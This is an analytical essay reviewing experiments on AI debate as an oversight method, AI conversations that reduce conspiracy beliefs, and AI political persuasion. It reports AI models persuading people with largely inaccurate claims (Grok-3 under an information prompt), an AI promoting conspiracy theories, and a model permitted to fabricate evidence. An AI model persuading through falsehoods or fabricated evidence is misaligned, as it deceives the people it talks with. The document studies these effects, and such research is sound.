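They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten narrower pairs of statements. Anyone who accepts the false general statement has a reason to accept the false narrower ones too. These are some of the statements about supersonic aircraft, in shortened form:

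| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | People have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. | Nobody has managed to build one that does so reliably. |
| Debated question | In the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. | In the 1970s the United States paid for exploratory research, then concluded that such flights were not viable. |
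| Related question | An accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market. | An accident in 2000 involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft were not feasible. |

Each person first chose between the two general statements. The researchers called those who chose the true one "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Everyone then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most people then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, each defending one statement. Another 80 instead had a consultancy, with a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Afterwards, everyone chose again.

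### Corrections and corruptions

Because people answered the same question twice, the researchers could count those who went from wrong to right (*corrections*) separately from those who went from right to wrong (*corruptions*). The two determine the change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = share corrected − share corrupted.

A method that moves 30 percent of people from a mistaken belief to a correct one, and another 30 percent the other way, changes most people's minds without changing overall accuracy.

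Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, as 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. In the consultancies, where people heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. The consultancies changed more minds than the debates did, but in both directions in roughly equal numbers. They also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates.

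Some of the gain from debate may be noise. People who are guessing can easily guess differently the second time, and 54 of the 92 started with the wrong answer. If 23 people picked at random from the 92 had switched, 13 or 14 would have gone from wrong to right. The actual figure of 19 is higher, but the study had no control group that answered twice without reading anything.

Two of the other experiments, in which 127 and 105 people read a debate and answered again before joining a group discussion, help to settle this. Adding them to the first 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. Of these, 58 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the reverse. Because about half started out right, random switching would have produced roughly equal numbers of each. The overall gain of 10 percentage points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect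 than the 16 points in the main experiment.

The discussions that followed did little to improve accuracy. In the experiment where people talked only with one another, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 while accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

In the main experiment, about a third of the people who answered wrongly before the debate chose the right narrower statement afterwards, whether their general belief was false (13 of 36) or true (6 of 18). The number of right answers rose more among people with the false general belief (from 9 to 20 of 45) than among those with the true one (from 29 to 33 of 47) because more people in the false-belief group started with a wrong answer. More than half of that group were still wrong after the debate.

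Many of these people may also have started with something weaker than a belief. Few probably had firm views on American aviation policy in the 1970s, and changing their minds about it wouldn't lose them friends, as it might with evolution or climate change.

### The same count with claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a topic on which people have firm views. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. Both groups then judged specific claims. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, which someone who strongly believes in masks might reject.

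With debate, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent in the mainstream group and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among sceptics. With consultancy, it fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent in the mainstream group but rose from 59.3 to 64.3 percent among sceptics. Corrections and corruptions explain most of the difference between the two methods. The table gives them as shares of all the judgments in each group, beside those from the experiments on little-known topics:

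| Judges | Method | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known topics | Debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| | Consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| | Consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Debate | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| | Consultancy | 19.9% | 14.9% |

In all three groups, a single adviser corrected about as many people as a debate did. Debate did better because fewer people switched from the right answer to a wrong one. This makes sense if people give up the right answer mostly when nobody defends it, since one side of a debate always defends it.

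Before any debate, the sceptics got almost as many of the COVID-19 claims right as the mainstream group did, so they weren't mistaken in the way that the "erroneous" judges were. In the main experiment on little-known topics, only 20 percent of the people with the false general belief got the narrower question right, compared with 62 percent of those with the true one. The COVID-19 experiment therefore shows that debate can help people who distrust the scientific consensus, but it is weaker evidence on whether debate can correct the particular beliefs that make them distrust it.

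The mainstream group was 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The 68 judges made 896 judgments, and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. When the researchers allowed for this, the difference between the groups was no longer clear (p = 0.13), so it would be rash to conclude that debate suits one group better. In the NeurIPS version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

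In their data, right and wrong advisers persuaded similar shares of all judges, as the previous section described, but fewer judges started out disagreeing with the right advisers. Among judges who initially disagreed with their adviser, right advisers persuaded 75 percent and wrong advisers 51 percent, so judges had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Debates corrected only 45 percent of the judges who started with the wrong answer, compared with the 75 percent corrected by a right adviser.

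Which method is better depends on how often the adviser is right. Judges ended up correct in 84 percent of consultancies with a right adviser and 37 percent of those with a wrong one. If an adviser is right a fraction *q* of the time, and judges react to it in the same way, then

accuracy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

Accuracy without the debate exceeds the 70 percent that judges achieved with it once *q*, the chance that the adviser is right, is above about 0.7. Someone whose adviser is right nine times in ten would therefore do better without the debate, at least on questions like these. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, the situation that worries AI safety researchers.

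### What the related question measures

A corrected answer may show only that a person sided with one of the debaters. To test for a broader effect, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people a different question on the same general topic after the debate. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban, for example, had to choose between the two statements about the accident in 2000.

Before the debate, 50.6 percent of these people chose the right statement about the debated question. Afterwards, 58.4 percent chose the right statement about the related one. The paper says the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics, but the evidence is thin. The two figures come from different questions, so the second question may just have been easier. The researchers therefore tested whether 58.4 percent was better than guessing, and reported p = 1.0. The value is that high because they had raised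 their p-values to allow for the large number of tests. Without that adjustment, it would be about 0.14, meaning that if all 89 people had guessed, a result at least this far from 50 percent would occur about one time in seven.

The paper's other argument is that people did about equally well on the debated question (57.6 percent) and the related one (58.4 percent). But the sample is so small that the true difference could be 13 points or more in either direction.

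Even a clear result would not have shown that people understood the arguments. The researchers told the debaters to reason from the general statement on their side and never to assume the opposite one. They had good reason to, since the debater with the false statement might otherwise have drifted into agreeing with its opponent. But as a result, a debate about the 1970s ban was also a debate about whether supersonic aircraft exist. A reader who came away believing that they do would naturally choose the commercial flight over the failed test flight, even if she had forgotten every reason the debaters gave or had taken one debater's word for it. Someone who remembered the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000 could have given the same answer without reading the debate.

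A rough calculation shows that adopting the general statement could account for the whole result. Across the experiments, people's first answers to the narrower questions matched their general belief 67 percent of the time. If *g* is the share of people who hold the true general belief after the debate, and their answers still match it 67 percent of the time, then

accuracy on the related question = 0.67*g* + 0.33(1 − *g*).

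This comes to 58.4 percent when *g* is about 0.75. Before the debate, 46 percent of this group held the true general belief. If reading the debate raised that to 75 percent, the change could explain the 58.4 percent even if nobody followed an argument. The researchers asked about the general belief only once, at the start, so we don't know whether it changed.

Another possibility is that the debates weakened people's mistaken belief but left them unsure rather than convinced of the true one. Of the 48 people who started with the false general belief, 15 were right before the debate and 23 were right afterwards, about as many as guessing would give. Of the 41 who started with the true belief, 30 were right before and 29 afterwards.

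### Questions that need the argument

A question that tests understanding should have two answers that both fit the true general statement, so that accepting it is no help in choosing between them. The published extract from the supersonic debate would support several. In it, the debater on the true side argues that regulators banned supersonic flights over American territory because of sonic booms, which kept Concorde off coast-to-coast routes. An experimenter could ask:

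- Would the ban have done more harm to a service from New York to Los Angeles or to one from New York to London?
- Would the reason for the ban apply to a supersonic aircraft that nobody on the ground could hear?

Someone who understood the argument would choose Los Angeles, because most of the route to London is over the sea. They would answer no to the second question. Believing that supersonic aircraft exist isn't enough to answer either question. Both are transfer questions, like those researchers ask about mathematical proofs.

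A third question could test whether people can judge how well a claim is supported. The other debater argues that the United States cannot have banned supersonic airliners, because a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A good answer would point out that governments can ban things in advance, as many have done with human cloning. A person needs no knowledge of aviation to see this, but might miss it and still side with the right debater.

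The existing related questions could also be useful with a different control group. The experimenter could tell this group that supersonic aircraft exist, without giving any arguments, and then ask about the accident. If the group did as well as people who had read the debate, the debate would have helped with that question only by telling readers that such aircraft exist.

The scoring could even penalise people who know the subject. The debater dates the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976, so the "existing market" in the true statement is doubtful. The false statement is partly right, since the United States paid for work on a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experts checked their statements. The surest way to score a point here is to notice which answer goes with which general statement.

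### Judges who can't check the facts

People judging a hidden story could rely on quotations that the software had verified. In the debates on little-known topics, judges had nothing similar, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. When one debater writes that Concorde carried passengers and the other writes that no such service was possible, a reader without background knowledge has to decide whom to believe. She can look for contradictions or compare how detailed the two accounts are, but she is still relying on the debaters' word. In many of the corrections, the judge may therefore have deferred to the debater who sounded better informed.

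Checking seems to matter for AI judges too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in experiments on code and logic, debate helped when the judge treated criticism as a reason to verify the answer rather than as authoritative. An AI judge can verify the answer to a logic problem because the problem contains all the information it needs.

On the little-known topics, AI judges were poor substitutes for people. The researchers told some models to answer as if they held the false general belief, but also to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right narrower statement 13 percent of the time before debates and 8 percent afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent. These results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how anyone gives up a mistaken belief.

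### Debaters that argue against their own answer

Judges may also do better because the debater on the false side argues less convincingly. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably learned from its training data that supersonic aircraft exist, and in every debate on the topic, one of its two copies had to argue that they don't.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to break the law or break a promise. They asked four AI models each question several times in different words, kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, taking both sides in turn, and a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four were more persuasive when they defended the answer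 they had originally given.

If people react in the same way, the true side has an advantage in any debate where the AI models would give the correct answer themselves, and it may win without better arguments. The advantage could disappear with a model that is better at defending answers it would not give.

However, the evidence for such an advantage is indirect. No people served as judges, and the AI judge favoured the same side of a question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whichever models were debating and whichever side each took. AI models learn from similar text, so the judge probably often favoured the side that matched a debater's own answer. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which side their author favoured, it rated those that went against the author's own answer as clearer and more relevant. This is evidence against the idea that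 models argue badly for positions they would not choose.

An experimenter could test this on people by choosing factual questions that the debating model consistently gets wrong. The debater defending the true answer would then be arguing against its own answer. If judges still became more accurate, the debater's own position could not be the reason. If they became less accurate, debate would be least reliable where the model is mistaken, and judges could not tell from the debate that it was.

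## AI conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser who was right corrected more people than a debate did. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested an adviser of that kind, an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory each participant believed. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. The AI summarized the theory in one sentence, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it 50 or higher then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI and rated the sentence again. A control group talked with the AI about something else.

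Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers asked the first group again after two months, belief had not risen again. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, so people who accepted every claim would rarely have been misled.

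In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a formal warning to the paper because the researchers had applied their screening rules for participants inconsistently, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. That September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cut the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 and left the average reduction in belief at about 20 percent of its initial level. The finding seems to hold, but it doesn't show why people changed their minds.

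### Removing one possible cause at a time

The AI's evidence may have convinced people, or they may have deferred to what they took for a neutral machine. A patient conversation may also have made them less defensive. Part of the fall in belief ratings could even have come from the wording of the statement people rated. This was the AI's one-sentence summary of their theory, and it often included their own evidence, so someone who gave up one piece of evidence might have rated the summary lower while still believing the theory.

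Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments, with 2,193 people in total, to separate these explanations. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,290 people to the original conversation or to one of seven versions that each changed one feature. If the effect shrinks when a feature is missing, that feature probably contributed to it.

| Version | What changed | People | Average fall in belief |
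|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI's instructions were to give accurate information, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as much | 137 | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Aim disclosed | Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
| No facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
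| General summary | The rated sentence left out the person's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before they explained their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. Its instructions barred the AI from using counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, though the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI told one person who believed the moon landing was a hoax that the theory was like a thrilling film, and it praised the collective effort behind the real landing. That person's rating fell from 83 to 39, but most people's ratings in this group changed very little.

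Removing features one at a time can miss causes that can substitute for each other. If the AI's apparent neutrality and its friendly tone were each enough to make people less defensive, removing only one would change little. Costello and colleagues did not remove features in combination.

### A single message, a control group and the limits of precision

The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer AI model, tested whether the conversation itself was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. In a control group that chatted about firefighters, pets or the American medical system, it fell by 1.4 points. After subtracting the control group's change, the share of the effect that one message preserved was

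(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) = 0.79.

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 100 percent. Even after the full conversation, most people stayed on the believing side, and only 23 percent of those who started above 50 ended below it.

The first experiment had no control group, so its figures include some drift unrelated to the AI. If the drift was also 1.4 points there, the standard conversation lowered belief by about 9.5 points and the version without facts by about 2.4. Roughly a quarter of the effect would then have remained without any evidence or reasoning.

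The results for the other six versions are less precise than they look in the table. Each comparison with the standard conversation had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by odds of between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, depending on the version, but those odds roughly halve if one assumes beforehand that any difference is likely to be smaller.

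This matters most for the version that disclosed the AI's aim. After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, disclosure reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them.

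### How much of the effect could be deference

If people had simply deferred to the AI's verdict, their beliefs should have changed nearly as much when it gave no facts, because it still told them that the theory was false. In an experiment on claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, likewise found that tailored AI conversations lowered belief more than a statement that the claim was incorrect. An AI's assertion alone seems to have little effect on belief.

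However, the AI may have seemed less authoritative in the version without facts. About 24 percent of participants in that version complained that the AI had strayed off topic or dealt with their points superficially, compared with 4 percent in the other versions. People may defer to an adviser who sounds informed but stop deferring when the adviser dodges the question.

Another test is whether the effect depends on how much people trust AI. Before the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they generally trust new AI technologies. Costello and colleagues pooled their second new experiment with the two from 2024, which gave them 2,594 people. Compared with the control groups, the conversation lowered belief by about

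14.1 + 2.13 × (trust − average trust)

points. For someone one standard deviation (1.58 points) below average, that is 10.7 points. Average trust was about 4.3 in the new experiment, so for someone who chose the lowest answer the formula gives about 7 points, half of the average effect.

Trust in AI therefore increases the effect, but the effect is still large among people who have little of that trust. The formula may still understate the role of deference. A single question measures trust imprecisely, which tends to make the slope too shallow. The question is also about AI in general, and someone who is wary of AI might still believe a particular claim that comes with a name and a date. The slope may also reflect more than deference to AI, since people who trusted institutions were also easier to persuade in the 2024 experiments.

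Changing how people see the source gives better evidence than measuring their trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked about as well when people believed they were talking to a human expert, so people probably weren't deferring to the AI because it was a machine. They could still have deferred in both cases, since people also defer to experts. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI was less persuasive to participants who had been led to see it as politically biased, so how people see the source can matter, even if what it says matters more.

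Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most such experiments never measure what people think the AI is, so researchers may mistake the effect of its authority for the effect of its arguments. They read the 2024 transcripts and found that some people resisted the chatbot because they thought it was gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Someone who dismisses the AI for this reason may not have weighed its arguments at all, and the same could be true of someone who accepts everything it says.

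Some evidence suggests that people did not simply accept whatever the AI argued. Another AI model judged about 70 percent of the theories in the first new experiment to be false or mostly false. After the standard conversation, belief in these fell by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 points for all theories. That implies a fall of only about 5 points for the rest, most of which were at least partly true. The AI presumably had a weaker case against those theories, so people may have been responding to the quality of its arguments. But it may also have conceded more or sounded less certain about them, in which case belief would have fallen less even among people who deferred to it.

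### From needing facts to understanding them

Suppose a man thinks the moon landing was staged because the American flag stands out from its pole as if in a wind. One thing the AI claimed in these experiments was that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. If he follows the argument, he sees that such a flag would stand out without any wind, so the way it stands out no longer supports his theory. He should also see that the rod doesn't prove anyone reached the moon, since a film studio could have used one too.

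Another man might never connect the rod with the wind, but be impressed that the AI gave such a detail and decide that it must be right about the landing. Both men would lower their ratings after hearing about the rod but might not if they heard instead that the theory resembles a thrilling film, so the experiment would count them both as people who needed facts.

Even the man who follows the argument takes the AI's word about the rod. He is deferring to the AI on a premise, but he can still work out for himself how that premise affects his theory. An experimenter studying understanding should therefore ask what people can do with the claims they accept, as well as whether they trust the source.

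Accepting claims on trust is risky because false ones can sound just as convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and that truth had no consistent advantage. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so much of its success must have come from inaccurate claims that people didn't recognise as inaccurate. This failure shows poor discernment but not necessarily poor understanding, because someone who reasons perfectly from a false premise can still reach a false conclusion.

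McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong, and that tools for checking its answers could make them more sceptical. Giving such a tool to only some participants in an experiment on conspiracy beliefs would show how much of the chatbot's effect on those beliefs depends on claims participants cannot check.

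It is also unclear whether the version without facts worked poorly because it lacked evidence, reasoning or both. Its instructions banned the two together, and the AI used stories and appeals to feeling instead. In its first message, it asked 91 percent of people to think about others affected by the events, compared with 54 percent in the standard version. Length can't explain the weak effect, because the version with short replies was even shorter and worked well. The stories probably didn't do much harm either, since people whose AI told more of them were not clearly less persuaded, though nobody randomised the stories separately.

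The reasoning may have mattered as much as the facts. Across both new experiments, the number of specific factual claims in a conversation did not predict how far belief fell. Belief fell further when more of the AI's claims were inferences, such as that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of inferences was associated with a further fall of 1.5 points. This is consistent with people following the reasoning, but the AI chose its arguments to suit each person, so people who heard more inferences may have been easier to persuade anyway.

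A useful extra version of the experiment would give people accurate, specific facts that are irrelevant to their theory. The AI could tell a moon-landing sceptic how tall the rocket was and what the astronauts ate, in the same confident tone, before stating that the landing was real. If belief fell as far as usual, people would be responding to how expert the AI sounds. This version would repeat the old comparison of strong and weak arguments while holding the amount of detail constant.

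### What people said had persuaded them

In the first new experiment, participants whose ratings had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what they had found persuasive. The others explained why they had not been persuaded. An AI model sorted the answers by theme. Persuaded participants mentioned facts, evidence and logic far more often than the expertise or trustworthiness of the AI they had talked with.

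These answers are weak evidence of what people were thinking. The question was worded as if the AI's comments had persuaded them, and they may have cited facts because that seems a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than being impressed by a machine. Both men in the flag example could truthfully write that the AI had told them something they hadn't known. The theme also covered anyone who mentioned facts, logic or common sense, whether or not they could explain how a fact counted against their theory.

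A few answers suggest how well people had followed the argument. About 5 percent of the persuaded mentioned that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide, which at least has a clear link to the conclusion. Some people whose belief had not fallen said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against their view. Like the students who could not identify the main claim of a text, they had missed what the AI was arguing for.

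### The question nobody asked

The new experiments did not test comprehension. They measured the outcome only with the rating and, in the first experiment, the short explanation. A researcher could check whether the existing explanations correctly restate one of the AI's arguments, but this would underestimate understanding, because people were asked what was persuasive and many answered in a few words.

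In the 2024 experiments, average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation, although each person had discussed only one theory. This might look like a sign of understanding, since people may have learned a general lesson, such as that large secrets tend to leak, and applied it to other theories. They may also have noticed that the AI disapproved of conspiracy theories and lowered all their ratings a little. To test whether people had applied a lesson to other theories, researchers would have to ask them for the reasons behind their ratings.

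The lasting effect also doesn't show that people remembered the arguments, because a changed belief may persist after people forget the reasons for it. In Omagh, participants lost about half of their lead in listing reasons within a month, whereas the AI's effect on belief lasted at least two months.

The most useful addition would be a short test on the argument each person had heard, with at least one question that changes a detail. The man who heard about the flag could answer these:

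- Why does the rod matter to the claim that there was wind?
- Suppose a film showed the flag still waving an hour after anyone had touched it. Would the rod explain that?

A good answer to the first question is that the rod holds the flag out without wind. The answer to the second is no, because a rod explains why the flag stays spread out but not why it keeps moving. Since people choose their own theories, an AI model could draft the questions for each conversation, and researchers could check a sample. As with the tests on proofs, similar people who have not yet heard the argument should answer the same questions.

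If belief fell as much among people who failed the comprehension test as among those who passed, most of the effect would not depend on understanding. A larger fall among those who passed would be harder to interpret, because they might also be better informed or more open to evidence. The researchers could then randomly assign people to hear the facts alone or the facts with an explanation of how they bear on the conspiracy theory. If the explanation raised test scores but belief fell no further than with the facts alone, the explanation would have improved understanding without making the facts more persuasive.

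## AI conversations about politics and the number of facts in them

An AI that could not use facts or reasoning did little to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Facts also seem to matter when an AI argues about politics, where the conclusion is usually a policy that people can reasonably support or oppose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which people in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. The researchers checked all 466,769 factual claims the AI models made.

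### Three questions about one policy

Before and after the conversation, people answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100: how far they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second answer and averaged the three. They compared people whom the AI had tried to persuade with a control group, most of whom had chatted with an AI about something like cats or working from home.

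Averaging three answers makes the measure steadier, but it also mixes a prediction about a policy's consequences with a judgement of the policy. Suppose Owen, who opposes the road charge because it is unfair to cleaners, gives it 20 for support, 75 for being a bad idea and 60 for good consequences. With the second answer reversed, his average is (20 + 25 + 60) / 3 = 35. If an AI convinces him that traffic would speed up more than he had thought, he might raise the last answer to 75 and leave the others alone, which would bring his average to 40. The experiment would record five points of persuasion, although he opposes the charge as firmly as before.

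### Counting the claims

In each conversation, the AI followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The most persuasive was an instruction to present new facts and evidence, which raised agreement by 10.6 points compared with the control group. An instruction only to be as persuasive as possible raised it by 8.3 points. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before offering arguments, were less persuasive than either.

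The prompts that led the AI to make more factual claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, but it is very uncertain because there were only eight prompts (plausible range 0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of agreement, and this estimate is more precise (0.23 to 0.38).

Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, they can conclude that the information prompt caused more persuasion, but not that the number of claims did. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes this point about conversation experiments in general. It gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, who would have different conversations even if both were assigned to the same uncivil chatbot. Comparing averages for whole prompts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, keeps such differences between people from distorting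 the result. But the information prompt also told the AI to build a logical case, explain abstract ideas with analogies and answer common misconceptions. Any of these instructions could help a reader follow an argument and might explain some of the persuasion.

### Less accurate and more persuasive

The researchers had an AI model with web search score each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

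The share was lower where the AI was most persuasive. These are results from the third experiment, in which people also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". The first figure in each cell is for the other seven prompts and the second is for the information prompt:

| AI model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Felt learning (out of 100) | Gain in agreement |
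|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 66 → 72 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 71 → 80 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 67 → 79 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 66 → 75 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, more than half of what Grok-3 presented as fact was inaccurate. People still agreed with it more than under the other prompts and felt that they had learned more. So neither a rise in agreement nor a feeling of having learned a lot shows that people learned something true.

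However, these people did not necessarily learn fewer true things. If we multiply the number of claims by the share that were accurate, the information prompt appears to have raised Grok-3's accurate claims from about 9 or 10 per conversation to 16, and its inaccurate ones from 3 or 4 to 19. Someone could have come away with more true beliefs and far more false ones, but we can't tell because the experiments didn't test what people knew afterwards.

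The table also shows that models that make more claims aren't always more persuasive. With either kind of prompt, Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

An AI also doesn't have to be inaccurate to persuade. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The false claims may be a by-product of asking for so many facts, since an AI that has used its best evidence may turn to worse evidence. In one test, the researchers told a model that it could make up evidence. This did not make it more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of more thorough lying. Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

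Telling an AI to stick to the truth made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but the same instruction may have less effect in politics, because an honest advocate for either side of most policies has plenty of facts to choose from.

### Signing a petition

Ratings of agreement also don't measure what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, such as one to end the suffering of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page and submitted a name and email address. People who talked with an AI that tried to persuade them were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

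The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, combining five AI models with three kinds of prompt. In conditions where people said they had learned more, their support for the petition rose more (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no more likely to sign it (−0.15). The correlations were almost the same in the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies (0.85 and −0.16). Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy let the AI combine all the others and raised signing by 23.7 points.

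One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. The conversations raised support mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, and raised signing mostly among those who had. Nadia, who already supports the road charge and can explain it, might sign a petition for it because an AI asked her to sign now, without changing her mind or learning anything. Signatures are therefore no better than ratings as evidence of understanding.

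The experiments also raised money for the groups behind the petitions. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the persuasive AI donated about 8 pence more of their bonus, which ranged from 50 pence to £4.

### What 15 averages say about one person

The correlation of 0.87 is easy to misread as a fact about people, as if those who felt they had learned most were those whose support rose most. It compares the averages of 15 groups, and averages can move together even if the individual answers do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tells stories to one group and gives facts to another. In each group, half the people feel that they learned less and half that they learned more:

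| | Felt they learned less | Felt they learned more | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Learning 30, support +6 | Learning 70, support +4 | Learning 50, support +5 |
| Facts | Learning 50, support +10 | Learning 90, support +8 | Learning 70, support +9 |

The group with higher average learning also has higher average support. But within each group, people who felt they had learned more changed their minds less. If the four sets of people are equally large, the correlation between learning and support across individuals is zero.

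The correlations also rest on only fifteen averages. By the usual approximation, the true value behind the correlation of 0.87 is probably between 0.64 and 0.96, so the link with support is fairly secure. The correlation of −0.15 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. Each condition had only about 430 people, so chance could move its signing rate by a couple of points. If the conditions truly differed by little more than that, the noise would hide a real link. The second experiment makes a strong link less likely but, with only eight strategies, can't rule out a moderate one.

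Even a correlation across individuals would only have involved how much people *said* they had learned. Students in polished physics lectures felt they had learned more than other students felt they had, although the others had actually learned more. People can misjudge what they learn from chatbots just as badly. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Its users generally reported knowing more about politics afterwards, but people who liked AI were more likely to say so, and the odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots daily as for those who rarely or never did. Practised users may really get more out of a chatbot, but they may also give higher ratings to anything they like.

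*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) avoids the problem by treating political knowledge and people's confidence in their own understanding as separate outcomes of a conversation with AI. The petition experiments could have done the same with a few factual questions about each cause.

### AI against champion debaters

People may have responded to the number of claims itself or to something that comes with it, such as long and confident messages. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these two possibilities by slowing the AI down.

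The researchers first compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, all working by text. The strongest of the humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. Compared with a control group, ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points and the debaters raised it by 8.3. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

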